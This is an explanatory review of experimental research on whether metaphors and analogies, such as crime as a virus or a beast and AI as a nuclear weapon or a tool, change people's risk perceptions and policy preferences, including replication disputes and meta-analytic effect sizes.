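# Do metaphors and analogies change what people think about AI risk? The experimental evidence

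## Metaphor, analogy and how their effects are measured

People who fear artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it to nuclear weapons, pandemics or an arms race, while those who welcome it compare it to tools or electricity. Psychologists, political scientists and advocacy groups have run experiments to test whether such comparisons change how dangerous people think something is and what they want done about it.

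In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as ..." (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Read literally, the statement compares these risks only in importance, and leaves open whether AI resembles pandemics or nuclear war in other ways and what anyone should do about it. In the same release, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, used the comparison to argue for action. He said that countries had cooperated successfully to reduce the risk of nuclear war, so AI needs an effort on the same level, and that few people had pandemics in mind before COVID-19, so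 it was not too early to set up institutions for AI.

If a reader is more worried after reading the release, the cause may be the nuclear comparison, the word "extinction", which is alarming without any comparison, or the fame of the people who signed. Advocates can't use a study to decide which of these to keep unless it separates the effects of the metaphor, the whole message and the person delivering it.

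### Terms

A metaphor describes one thing in terms of another, as in calling crime a beast. An analogy explicitly compares two things and draws a conclusion, as in "AI is like nuclear weapons, so it needs inspectors." The source is the familiar thing a comparison draws on, and the target is the thing it describes. An entailment is a conclusion about the target that the source suggests.

Cognitive scientists largely agree on where entailments come from. *Analogical Reasoning* (Gentner and Smith, 2012) gives the example of comparing an electric circuit to a plumbing system. According to Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, people match the two by the relations within each rather than by how the parts look. Pressure drives water through a pipe as a battery drives current through a wire. If the source has something connected to those shared relations that the target lacks, people carry it over to the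 target. Someone who knows that a narrow pipe passes less water may infer that a thin wire passes less current. That inference is correct, but Gentner stresses that such inferences aren't guaranteed to be, and that people still have to check them against what they know of the target.

In *AI is Like…*, a review of AI metaphors and their bearing on policy, Maas (2023) uses "metaphor" and "analogy" more or less interchangeably because people seem to process them in similar ways. The distinction is still useful in experiments. A reader who favours inspectors after seeing "AI is like nuclear weapons, so it needs inspectors" may simply have accepted the stated conclusion. With a bare metaphor, readers have to draw the conclusion themselves, so a change of mind is better evidence that the comparison influenced them.

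Metaphor and analogy both belong to the wider subject of framing. In Entman's often-cited definition (*Framing*, 1993), to frame an issue is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a certain view of the problem, its cause, its morality or its remedy. An emphasis frame stresses some considerations over others and need not contain a metaphor. For example, in surveys about AIDS that Entman cites, most Americans supported the rights of people with the disease when the question emphasized civil liberties, and most supported mandatory testing when it emphasized public health. A metaphorical frame uses a metaphor to make some features and remedies more prominent. Burgers, Konijn and Steen (2016) argued in *Figurative framing* that researchers should treat metaphors as frames because metaphors carry content about the issue.

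### How a comparison could change a policy preference

Entman's definition also suggests how a comparison could lead to an opinion about policy. The comparison "AI is like nuclear weapons" first selects certain features of AI. According to Maas, it draws policymakers' attention to geopolitics, development races between states, and global proliferation. It leaves out AI that drafts emails or sorts photographs. The selected features then suggest what causes the problem, namely that rival governments build the technology in haste and that it spreads to more and more actors. A reader who accepts that diagnosis can easily find remedies in the nuclear age, such as treaties, inspections, and control of scarce materials.

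Maas associates the metaphor "AI is a tool" with questions of reliability and engineering, and with the idea that people have no special relation to AI, since a tool is not a subject. If a tool does harm, presumably it was faulty or somebody misused it. Product standards, liability for the maker and penalties for careless users fit that diagnosis better than an international treaty does.

An analogy can fail to persuade a reader at any of these steps. Someone who has never heard of nuclear inspectors cannot infer that AI needs them. Someone with firm views may notice the frame and resist it. Entman points out that a frame in a text does not guarantee influence, and that a committed civil libertarian might reject mandatory AIDS testing however strongly the question stressed public health. The comparison can even give readers a reason to object, because, as Gentner reports, people who line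 up two cases tend to notice differences between the matching parts. Enriched uranium and advanced computer chips are both scarce inputs that a regulator might control, but uranium is radioactive and chips are not, which makes hidden chips harder to detect. A reader who follows the nuclear analogy carefully may therefore see why AI inspections would be difficult.

A single metaphor or analogy can also suggest opposite remedies, which makes the experiments harder to interpret. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) mentions proposals for AI counterparts to both the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, and the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. When people are told that AI is like nuclear weapons, some may want a treaty while others want their own country to develop advanced AI first. If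 researchers ask only whether the government should spend more on AI, the two reactions could cancel out and look like indifference.

### The basic experiment

Most of the evidence comes from one design. Researchers recruit a few hundred or a few thousand people and randomly assign them to read different texts. One group reads the metaphor or analogy, while a control group reads either no message or the same message without the feature being tested. Everyone then answers the same question, such as how worried they are about AI or whether they would support a law on it. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in age, party, knowledge and earlier opinions, as well as in traits nobody measured. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the difference is due to the text.

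When the outcome is a yes or a no, researchers usually report the effect in percentage points. Entman describes an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the text said the safe option would save 200 people, 72 percent chose it. When the text said the same option would let 400 die, 22 percent did, a difference of 50 percentage points. This effect is a poor benchmark for metaphors because the two descriptions state the same facts, whereas "tool" and "nuclear weapon" make different claims about AI, and a reader can think one of them false.

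When the outcome is a rating, researchers often use an effect size called d: the difference between the two group means, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the mean. Imagine that people rate their support for an AI law from 1 to 7. The control group averages 4.5, the group that read the comparison averages 4.8, and the standard deviation is 1.5. Then

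d = (4.8 − 4.5) / 1.5 = 0.2

Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Researchers can use d to compare studies with different scales. On a yes-or-no question that splits opinion almost evenly, a d of 0.2 corresponds to a difference of roughly eight percentage points.

Detecting a small effect takes a large sample. With 500 people in each group and opinion evenly split, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to six percentage points between the groups. Estimating an effect to within two points takes nearly 5,000 people per group. A study with 100 readers per group therefore rules out very little if it finds "no effect" of a metaphor, and if it finds a dramatic effect, it should be repeated before anyone relies on it.

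### Three contrasts, three questions

Studies of metaphor use three designs, which differ in what the two groups read and therefore in what the experiment can show. People who cite the results often mix these designs up.

| Contrast | One group reads | The other group reads | What a difference shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphor A against metaphor B | A passage that calls AI a weapon | The same passage, with "tool" for "weapon" | The choice between these two metaphors matters |
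| Metaphor against literal wording | "Companies are in an arms race to build AI" | "Companies are competing to build AI" | The metaphor adds something to the plain statement |
| Message against no message | An appeal with a nuclear comparison, expert warnings and a proposed law | Nothing, or a text on another subject | The appeal as a whole moves opinion |

Two metaphors can shift opinion in opposite directions, so comparing them gives the sharpest contrast but also makes the result ambiguous. If support for a law is ten points higher among readers of "weapon" than among readers of "tool", "weapon" may have raised support by ten points, "tool" may have lowered it by ten, or both may have contributed. An advocate therefore can't use the gap to choose between a metaphor and plain language.

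Comparing a metaphor with literal wording provides a baseline that comparing two metaphors lacks. In *Attractive or repellent?*, Boeynaems, Burgers and colleagues (2023) showed anti-immigration rhetoric to people who vote for right-wing populist parties, and varied whether the text contained figures of speech such as hyperbole. The figurative language pushed these voters' opinions away from their party's position, mainly among those with weak ties to the party. Had the researchers compared only two equally off-putting figures of speech, they would have found no difference and missed the backlash. But a matching literal version is hard to write. "Competing" is milder than "arms race", and it also drops the suggestion that the competition is dangerous. If the two groups then disagree, the cause may be the metaphor or the extra claim. A fairer control would state the danger in plain words.

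Campaigners mostly want to know whether to send a message at all, and the right test for that is a comparison with no message. This comparison cannot show that the metaphor caused the result, because the appeal in the table also contains facts, a threat, an endorsement by experts and a proposal, any of which might have persuaded readers on its own. It also cannot isolate the effect of the messenger. To do that, researchers have to keep the text fixed and change only the name attached to it. The most informative designs vary the name and the wording independently.

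### Which comparisons are in use

Three large collections record which comparisons people make, but none includes an experiment on how a comparison affects readers.

The broadest catalogue is Maas's, which sorts 55 analogies by what they describe: what AI is (a brain, an alien, a black box), how it works (an agent, a "stochastic parrot"), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal, a slave), what it is for (a weapon, the new electricity) and what side effects it has (a pollutant of society, a source of catastrophic risk). His definition is loose enough to include terms such as "software" and "autonomous system", which are closer to ordinary description than to metaphor. Maas also notes what each analogy emphasises to policymakers. He offers these notes as analysis rather than measurement, but they make good hypotheses for an experiment.

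Hatz reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from a single source, nuclear history. She groups them by problem: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. The borrowed remedies include an IAEA for AI, a non-proliferation regime, controls on chips modelled on those for fissile material, verification of treaties, and liability law from the nuclear power industry. Most of the works that discuss an IAEA for AI also stress that the model fits badly, because software is intangible, private companies lead the field, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. Hatz concludes that the analogy is useful even where it fails. Her main example is the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to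 lock in American dominance. Scholars read it as a warning against AI treaties that would do the same.

This is limited evidence about persuasion, for two reasons. Hatz included only works that engage with a nuclear case and make recommendations for AI, so an essay that merely dismissed the comparison would not have qualified. These works also discuss the analogy and its exceptions at length, while a participant in a survey experiment typically reads a sentence or a paragraph.

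Ordinary Americans use other comparisons. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 12,933 people on an online survey platform, "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" Respondents completed the phrase "AI is like … because …". The survey ran from May 2023 to August 2024, with monthly samples that matched the US population on gender, age, education and ethnicity. Removing unusable answers, including some that looked as if a chatbot had written them, left 11,790 metaphors. Software grouped these by meaning, and the researchers merged the groups by hand into 20 dominant metaphors. The most common were tools and brains (about 10 percent each), followed by search engines (9 percent), assistants and robots (8 percent each) and computers (7 percent). One percent compared AI to a god, and 57 people (0.5 percent) compared it to a thief.

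No weapon, pandemic or arms race appears among the 20, partly because the question was about how AI works, not how dangerous it is. Even so, at least up to the summer of 2024, the comparisons common in expert debate were not the first to come to most people's minds. Experimenters who compare AI to nuclear weapons are probably giving many participants a new idea, while those who call it a tool are often repeating what participants already believe.

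Cheng and colleagues also found that people's metaphors predict their attitudes. Trust in AI and willingness to use it tended to be higher among people who called it a god or a brain, and lower among those who called it a thief. This doesn't prove that metaphors shape trust, because the participants chose their own. Someone who already distrusts AI, such as an illustrator who has lost work to it, may call it a thief for that reason. To test whether the word "thief" lowers trust, a researcher would have to randomly assign who reads it.

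## The crime experiments: virus, beast and a disputed replication

The best-known experiments that randomly assign metaphors are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) wrote a short report on Addison, an invented city where crime was rising. Half the readers read that crime was "a wild beast preying on" the city and "lurking in" every neighbourhood, and the other half that it was "a virus infecting" the city and "plaguing" every neighbourhood. The rest of the report was the same for everyone and was mostly statistics, such as a rise in murders from 330 in 2004 to more than 500 in 2007.

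To predict the metaphors' effects, the researchers first asked 28 other people how a city should handle a real virus or wild beast. People who imagined the virus wanted to find its source, stop it from spreading and teach residents better hygiene. People who imagined the beast wanted to hunt it down and cage or kill it. If readers carry these remedies over to crime, those who read "virus" should look for root causes and propose social reforms, such as better schools, while those who read "beast" should ask for police and prisons.

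### The 2011 experiments

In the first experiment, 485 students answered an open question about what Addison should do to reduce crime. Two coders, who did not know which version a student had read, sorted the answers into "reform" and "enforcement". Enforcement made up 74 percent of the usable answers from students who read the "beast" version and 56 percent from those who read the "virus" version.

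In the second experiment, the researchers changed only one word between the versions: "Crime is a beast ravaging the city of Addison" or "Crime is a virus ravaging the city of Addison." They analysed answers from 253 people on Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay. The gap was almost as large as in the first experiment, with 71 percent proposing enforcement after "beast" and 54 percent after "virus". Many people had simply asked for more police, which could mean more arrests or more officers acting as role models for the young. When the researchers sorted those answers by what each person thought police officers were for, the gap widened to 22 points (59 against 37 percent).

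When the researchers asked readers which part of the report had influenced them most, only 3 percent in the first experiment and 7 percent in the second named the metaphor. Most named the crime statistics, which were identical in both versions.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky also tested whether the word "beast" makes people favor enforcement just by bringing hunting and cages to mind, whatever it describes. They asked 236 people to give a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report that contained neither word. Enforcement came to 64 percent in one group and 65 percent in the other, so the word seems to matter only when it describes crime. These figures also provide a rough baseline, because the report said only that crime was "ravaging" the city. They fall between the 54 percent for reports that called crime a virus and the 71 percent for those that called it a beast, as if both metaphors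 had moved people. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to one experiment or the other, and everyone in the synonym experiment had just been thinking about a beast or a virus.

The last two experiments varied the position of the metaphor. Participants chose which of four areas (schools, the economy, the police or the prisons) they would investigate before advising the city. With the metaphor in the first sentence, 40 percent of "beast" readers and 22 percent of "virus" readers chose the police or the prisons. With the metaphor in the last sentence, the figures were 31 and 36 percent respectively, a difference well within chance. The researchers concluded that a metaphor affects how people interpret what they read afterwards. Later sentences in the report mention the city's "vulnerabilities" and weakened "defense systems", which readers interpret differently depending on whether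 they are thinking of disease or an attack. The two results differed significantly, but each experiment had fewer than 200 participants. The 18-point gap came from 178 people and has a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

The paper's most striking claim is that the metaphor seemed to matter more than whether someone was a Republican. Across the four online experiments, 48 percent of Republicans and 40 percent of everyone else gave answers that favoured enforcement, a gap of 8 points, compared with gaps of 18 to 22 points between the metaphors.

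### A list of measures, a memory test and a party difference

An open question shows which remedy people think of first, but they might drop it once they see the alternatives. Voters also usually choose among proposals that others have written. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, therefore gave participants a list of remedies: more street patrols, longer prison sentences, education reform with after-school programmes, and welfare programmes with new jobs. In two of the three experiments, the list also included neighbourhood watch programmes with community outreach, which the researchers counted as enforcement.

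A total of 939 people read the one-word version and picked the measure they thought best. Enforcement was the first choice of 42 percent of those who read "beast" and 31 percent of those who read "virus". This 11-point gap was smaller than the one with open answers, but a similar gap appeared in all three experiments (10, 13 and 11 points).

In a separate experiment, 226 people saw both metaphors at once, as the slogans of two city officials, and guessed which measure each official supported. Eighty-seven percent picked enforcement for the official who called crime a beast, and 40 percent picked it for the one who called crime a virus. People can evidently work out what the metaphors imply when asked, though they find "virus" less clear. The researchers later suggested that this is because people also talk about *fighting* a virus.

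The researchers also wanted a better test of whether the metaphors influenced people without their noticing. In 2011 they had relied on participants' own accounts of what swayed them, and participants who want to look rational will cite statistics. So they asked 524 people to fill in the blank in "Crime is a _____ ravaging the city of Addison." About half (47 percent) remembered the metaphor or a close synonym. Of those who remembered, 54 percent had chosen a measure that matched the metaphor they read, compared with 56 percent of those who had forgotten, so memory made no visible difference. This is decent evidence that a metaphor can affect people who don't recall it, but weaker evidence that they never noticed it, since they could have noticed the word, used it and then forgotten it.

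Republicans seemed less responsive than others. "Beast" raised the share choosing enforcement by 12 points among Democrats and 13 among Independents, but lowered it by 3 points among Republicans. Only 155 of the 939 participants were Republicans, and in the 2013 data alone the difference between them and the rest could be due to chance (p = .09). The difference became statistically significant when the researchers added two of their 2011 experiments, but this is not independent confirmation because they had already noticed the same pattern in the 2011 data.

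If the difference is real, it may reflect Republicans' firmer views on crime rather than a general resistance to metaphors. Thibodeau and Boroditsky thought this more likely, and they cited an experiment on climate policy in which the pattern was reversed. Calling a carbon charge an "offset" instead of a "tax" increased support among Republicans, while Democrats supported it under either name. If their explanation is right, which people a metaphor fails to persuade will depend on the issue.

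The share of people choosing enforcement varied widely across the 2013 experiments, which became important later. Counting readers of both metaphors together, it was 19 percent in one experiment, 76 percent in another and 39 percent in the third. This was partly because of the neighbourhood watch option, and the researchers estimated that adding it raised the enforcement share by 31 percentage points, nearly three times the effect of the metaphor.

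### Four experiments that found no effect

In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) thought the design left other explanations open, so they made three additions to it.

They wrote a version that began "Crime is a problem", to provide the baseline that a comparison of "beast" with "virus" lacks.

They also removed the supporting metaphors. After its first sentence, the original Addison text says that the city used to be "in good shape", that its "defense systems have weakened" and that it must "regain its strength". These phrases suit a body with an infection, and most of them also suit a city under attack by an animal, so the metaphor was not confined to one word. In the new version, the city had been "secure" and its security measures "less successful". If the effect depends on the later phrases as well as the single word, it should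 shrink or vanish with this change.

In two of the experiments, people ranked the measures both before and after reading. Random assignment is enough to show that two metaphors have different effects, but not whether anybody changed their mind in the direction of the metaphor, since both groups might have become keener on enforcement, one more than the other.

The first experiment had 253 Dutch participants, who read about the real town of Almere, and the second had 259 Americans, who read about Addison. The researchers dropped the early ranking from a third experiment, with 252 Americans, in case it had influenced the later one. They then calculated that each of these experiments had less than a 30 percent chance of detecting a small effect, so they ran a fourth with 1,026 people.

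They scored each person from 0 to 2 by how many of the person's top two measures were enforcement. None of the four experiments showed an effect of the metaphor. In the largest, the average score was 1.05 after "beast", 1.09 after "virus" and 1.10 after "problem". With a standard deviation of about 0.73, the difference between the two metaphors is a d of roughly −0.05, which is negligible and opposite to the predicted direction. Removing the supporting metaphors made no difference. When the researchers counted only first choices, as the original study had, 53 percent of people chose enforcement after "beast", 55 percent after "virus" and 56 percent after "problem".

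Simply reading about crime did seem to change opinion. The average score rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Dutch experiment and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the American one, by about the same amount in every version of the text. Steen and colleagues suggested that a text about rising crime makes people want tougher measures however it describes crime, which would mean the metaphor had no effect.

This result calls for caution, partly because people were answering somewhat different questions in the two rankings. The first was about the ten largest cities in the country, and the second was about one town in trouble. There was also no control group that ranked the measures twice without reading the text in between. Steen and colleagues noted that the text describes a sudden outbreak of crime, for which enforcement may be the sensible answer, and that three of the five measures counted as enforcement.

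### The neighbourhood watch problem

Thibodeau and Boroditsky's reply, *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), traced the disagreement to a single answer, "Develop neighborhood watch programs and do more community outreach." It combines neighbourhood watches, which are close to police work, with outreach, which is closer to social work. In 2011, 35 people rated each answer on a scale from 0 (entirely reform) to 100 (entirely enforcement). They put this one at 59, barely on the enforcement side. When the researchers repeated the task in 2014, 242 people put it at 37. Ratings of the other four answers hardly changed.

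In a second task, the same 242 people matched measures to metaphors and paired neighbourhood watches with "virus" more often than with "beast". The researchers concluded that neighbourhood watches now counted as reform, and that Steen and colleagues had used outdated scoring. They suggested possible reasons for the change, including the easing of the economic crisis and news stories about race and policing in 2013 and 2014, but didn't test any of them.

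They then ran a new experiment with 526 people, using the original text and all five measures. They combined the results with those of the 350 people in Steen's largest experiment who had read the original text with "beast" or "virus". Among these 876 people, the metaphor did affect which of the five measures people put first (p = .003). Most of the difference was in neighbourhood watches, which 32 percent of "virus" readers chose, compared with 20 percent of "beast" readers.

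Whether this supports the original theory depends on how one counts that answer. The table shows the share of first choices that favoured enforcement, calculated in three ways from Thibodeau and Boroditsky's published counts for the 876 people.

| Neighbourhood watches count as | Enforcement after "beast" | Enforcement after "virus" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement (2011 ratings) | 54% | 61% | −7 points |
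| Reform (2014 ratings) | 34% | 30% | +4 points |
| Neither (people who chose them left out) | 43% | 43% | about 0 |

"Virus" makes people tougher on crime under the old scoring, the opposite of the prediction, but the predicted effect returns under the new scoring. In 2013, Thibodeau and Boroditsky found that their result held up when they excluded people who chose neighbourhood watches. In the 2014 data, the effect disappears under the same check (bottom row). "Virus" readers were also slightly less likely than "beast" readers to choose welfare and jobs (18 against 24 percent), one of the two measures that raters placed furthest toward reform. The metaphor apparently moved people toward one ambiguous option, neighbourhood watches, which is hard to call a general shift toward reform.

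The statistical evidence for the predicted effect is also fragile. A gap of 4 points in a sample of 876 has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. The researchers reached statistical significance with a regression model that took account of sex, age, party and experiment. They chose which variables to keep with an automatic procedure, a method that tends to make results look more certain than they are. The chosen model also allowed the metaphor to affect men and women differently, and its estimates imply a clear effect among women and almost none among men. In 2011, however, the researchers had found that metaphors influenced both equally. The difference between the sexes could also be due to chance, so it is not a sound basis for further conclusions.

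Thibodeau and Boroditsky's second new experiment is better evidence because it avoids the scoring problem. They gave 521 people two options, street patrols or education reform. Of those who read "beast", 61 percent chose patrols, compared with 53 percent of those who read "virus". The researchers reported this as significant because 54.4 percent of all answers matched the metaphor, more than the 50 percent they expected by chance. But the gap between the two groups was 7.6 points, with a margin of error of about 8.5 points, so the result is consistent with a small effect in the predicted direction but doesn't establish one.

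### The dispute over the control version

In their reply, Thibodeau and Boroditsky also argued that ranking the measures in advance may tie people to their first answer, or lead them to guess that the researchers want a different one. That objection doesn't apply to Steen's third and fourth experiments, which left out the early ranking and still found no effect of metaphor.

The challenge to "Crime is a problem" is more serious. In a third rating task, 248 people rated how severe crime sounded in different sentences on a 100-point scale. "Problem" scored 58, while "beast" and "virus" scored close to 80, so "problem" conveys a milder message as well as a plainer one. "Horrific problem" matched the metaphors on severity, at 81, but people considered it a much more ordinary way to talk about crime. The researchers concluded that no wording is neutral and that removing a metaphor always changes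 the message.

This is a good reason not to treat "problem" as a neutral baseline for measuring each metaphor, but it cannot explain why the effects of "beast" and "virus" did not differ in Steen's experiments. It also matters less to someone drafting a leaflet, who has to choose between actual phrases and wants to know whether "beast" sways readers more than "problem". The reply leaves open how either metaphor compares with plain wording under the new scoring, because its reanalysis covered only people who had read one of the two metaphors.

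### What is left of the effect

The later data are hard to reconcile with an effect as large as the one reported in 2011. In 2015, Thibodeau and Boroditsky put the effect at 5 to 7 points, compared with a difference of 10 to 20 points between Republicans and other people. That reverses their earlier claim that the metaphor had a larger effect than party. They pointed out that they had changed only one word, and that a speaker can repeat and elaborate a metaphor, which might have a larger effect.

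Part of the decline probably comes from how people answered. The gap was 17 or 18 points when they wrote their own proposals and 11 points when they first chose from a list of measures, and Steen and colleagues never asked the open-ended question. A metaphor may be better at bringing a remedy to mind than at getting people to choose it over alternatives. Some of the decline may also be regression to the mean, since small studies with striking results often overestimate the effect.

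Christmann and Göhring (2016) tested the open question again in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*. They translated the first Addison text and analysed answers from 115 students and graduates. Some participants read that crime *is* a virus or a beast and others that it is *like* one, but this difference in wording had no overall effect. Christmann and Göhring reported a successful replication, with more proposals for enforcement after "beast". However, they used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction and so is easier to pass. They also left out the 26 percent of participants who had proposed reform and enforcement equally. When they scored those answers in the original way, as half a point for each side, the effect was no longer significant. With so few participants, the study could reliably detect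 only a medium or larger effect.

FORRT's online atlas of replications gives a more favorable picture of the 2011 paper, *Metaphors We Think With*. Its entry lists only the German study and marks it as successful, based on that study's abstract. The entry omits Steen's four experiments, which had 1,790 participants in total, perhaps because they were a follow-up to the 2013 paper.

Together, these studies make it likely that a one-word metaphor for crime can slightly change which remedy people prefer. They don't show that it reliably moves people toward the remedy it suggests, or that it works better than plain language. A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle the rest of the dispute. It would need several thousand participants, two or three clearly different remedies, a plain version that sounds equally severe, and a scoring rule that both sides accept in advance.

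### Repeating the metaphor and matching the remedy

Repeating a metaphor throughout a text might influence readers more than a single word does. Reijnierse and colleagues (2015) tested this in *How viruses and beasts affect our opinions (or not)*, with two experiments, one for each metaphor, on 354 and 361 people. Each person read one of five versions of a text about crime, which differed in how many sentences used the metaphor, and then rated how effective various measures would be. If repetition strengthens a metaphor's effect, people who read versions with more metaphorical sentences should give higher ratings to the measures that match the metaphor.

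The metaphors mostly did not raise people's ratings of the measures that matched them. In one experiment, ratings of matching measures tended upward once the researchers took people's politics into account. In the other, ratings of measures that did not match the metaphor tended upward instead. The researchers saw only limited support for their hypothesis and suggested that metaphors have subtler effects than people had assumed.

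A metaphor can also be extended into the proposal itself. In *Extended Metaphors are the Home Runs of Persuasion*, Thibodeau (2016) described social reform as a way to "treat" crime and tough enforcement as a way to "attack" it. People who had read that crime was a virus were more likely to endorse reform if the proposal used the language of treatment, and those who had read that it was a beast were more likely to endorse enforcement if the proposal used "attack". The matching wording did not help when the remedy itself did not fit the metaphor, as with "treating" a crime virus by hiring more police.

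In a companion paper, *Extended Metaphors are Very Persuasive*, Thibodeau, Berretta and Iyiewuare gave 988 people short texts on ten issues, including crime, education, housing and income inequality, each with two possible answers. People chose the answer that matched the metaphor 51.3 percent of the time when the answers were worded plainly and 54.9 percent when the wording also matched the metaphor. When the wording was swapped, so that the "virus" word described the "beast" remedy and vice versa, they chose it 50.1 percent of the time. A figure of 50 percent would mean the metaphor had no influence. The three results differed significantly overall (p = .036), but no two differed significantly from each other.

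These percentages look smaller than the ones from Addison partly because they measure something different. A match rate of 51.3 percent means that answers under the two metaphors differed by 2.6 points, and a rate of 54.9 percent means a gap of nearly 10 points. On crime alone, with plain wording, the gap was 7 points, almost the same as in the two-option experiment of 2015, though it is based on far fewer people. The average gap across all ten issues was much smaller. Metaphors may therefore have more effect on crime than on most topics, and anyone who treats the Addison results as typical may expect too large an effect on other issues.

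Matching language may help because the second metaphor reminds readers of the first and makes the logic of the remedy clearer, or simply because people like an answer that repeats a word they have just read. The swapped answers were meant to distinguish these explanations, since a liking for repeated words alone should have made the wrong remedy more popular. But in those answers the repeated word favored one remedy and the logic of the metaphor favored the other, so a result near 50 percent could mean that the two effects roughly cancelled out.

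The words "treat" and "attack" are also a poor choice for the purpose, since a doctor can attack a virus. When Thibodeau and colleagues split the ten issues by how distinctive the words were to one metaphor, matching language had a benefit only in the five with distinctive words. For crime, 55 percent of answers matched the metaphor when the language matched it, and 51 percent when the language was swapped. Another story described a scientist's research as either climbing a mountain or solving a puzzle, and the answers spoke of someone who "gains ground" or "looks for connections". For that story, the figures were 72 and 50 percent.

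## Meta-analyses: the size of the average effect

Crime may not be a typical topic, so estimating the general effect of metaphors requires experiments on many topics. A meta-analysis collects the experiments on a question, puts their results on a common scale, and averages them, usually giving more weight to more precise studies.

Three meta-analyses have pooled experiments that compare metaphors with literal wording. For example, in one pair of texts about regulating the internet, the metaphorical version warned of "toll booths" on the information superhighway, and the literal version warned of special fees for content providers.

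*The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (Sopory and Dillard, 2002) combined studies from 1983 to 2000. By a later count there were 29, including 12 unpublished works, mostly dissertations and master's theses. The average correlation between reading the metaphorical version of a message and changing one's attitude toward the message's position was r = 0.07, where 0 would mean the wording made no difference.

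Two later meta-analyses also found small effects. Van Stee (2018) pooled studies from 2001 to 2015 on a range of topics and found r = 0.09, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.12. Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019) included only studies on politics and found d = 0.11, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.14. The two sets of studies overlap in time and may share some experiments, so they are not fully independent. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) compared all three meta-analyses in *The Psychology of Framing*, the most recent large review of framing research, and concluded that metaphors are slightly more persuasive than comparable literal language. One of the reviewers, Thibodeau, ran the crime experiments.

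The political meta-analysis is the most useful of the three here because its outcomes include policy preferences and perceived threats. It covers 91 studies published between 2000 and 2017, with 34,783 participants. It included only studies that had a version without the metaphor, so it left out the original crime experiments but included the four by Steen and colleagues.

### Converting the averages into percentage points

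A correlation of 0.07 is hard to picture. When the two groups are the same size, this formula converts it to d:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = (2 × 0.07) / √(1 − 0.0049) ≈ 0.14

To get from d to percentage points, imagine that people's support for a law follows a bell curve, and that they answer "yes" when their support passes a certain threshold. If half the control group says yes, and the metaphor moves the whole curve by d standard deviations, the share who say yes becomes

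Φ(d) = Φ(0.14) ≈ 0.556

Φ(d) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point d standard deviations above its mean. Support therefore rises from 50 to about 56 percent. The gain is smaller when opinion is lopsided. If 10 percent of the control group supports the law, the same d of 0.14 raises support to just under 13 percent.

The number of people needed in each group to detect such an effect is

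n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 2 × 7.84 / 0.0196 = 800

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 comes from setting the study's power, its chance of detecting the effect if it is real, at 80 percent. The formula is for ratings. Yes-or-no answers contain less information, so detecting the same effect with them takes about 1,250 people per group. Even the largest of Steen's crime experiments had slightly less than a 50 percent chance of detecting a d of 0.14 between any two of its three wordings.

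The table applies these formulas to each of the averages.

| Experiments pooled | Average effect | Support rises from 50% to | People needed per group (ratings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Various topics, 1983–2000 | r = 0.07 (d = 0.14) | 56% | 800 |
| Various topics, 2001–2015 | r = 0.09 (d = 0.18) | 57% | 480 |
| Politics, 2000–2017 | d = 0.11 | 54% | 1,300 |
| Politics, metaphorical words only | d = 0.04 | 52% | 9,800 |
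| Politics, metaphorical concepts only | d = 0.22 | 59% | 320 |

### Metaphorical words and metaphorical concepts

The last two rows of the table split the political studies into two kinds. In 55 of them, the researchers changed the words, for instance by describing politics with "battle" and "attack" or the euro crisis with "casualties" and "under fire". The average effect in these studies was 0.04.

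The other 36 used what the meta-analysis calls metaphorical concepts. A common example is the "strategy frame", in which a news story covers an election as a contest of tactics. Such a story counts as metaphorical because the idea of strategy comes from war, even if the text contains no war words and just describes politicians as "using the issue to gain votes". The coders identified these studies by the names researchers had given their frames. They counted "game frame", because an election is not literally a game, but not "ethical frame". According to *Recategorizing political frames* (Brugman, Burgers and Steen, 2017), almost one in three experiments on political framing uses a frame of this kind.

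The researchers explain the larger effect by saying that a metaphorical concept shapes the whole text, whereas the other studies vary only a few words. But a story about tactics also makes different claims from a story about policy. Readers who become more cynical after learning that politicians are chasing votes may believe what they read without thinking of war or games. Many of these concepts are what this report calls emphasis frames, but with metaphorical names. Someone choosing between "arms race" and "dangerous competition" should therefore expect an effect closer to 0.04 than to 0.22.

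Metaphorical concepts also had a smaller effect when the topic was science or education (d = 0.11) than for other topics (d = 0.23). The science and education category included climate change, and messages about AI could easily fall into it.

The effect also varied with the type of outcome. Metaphorical words had an average effect of 0.27 on beliefs, such as who is to blame for a problem or how threatening it is, but only 0.03 on attitudes, such as support for a policy. They had no detectable effect on what people intended to do. If this pattern holds for AI, a metaphor might make people see more danger without making them much more likely to support a law. The figure for beliefs is uncertain, though, since it comes from 16 studies and has a confidence interval of 0.06 to 0.48.

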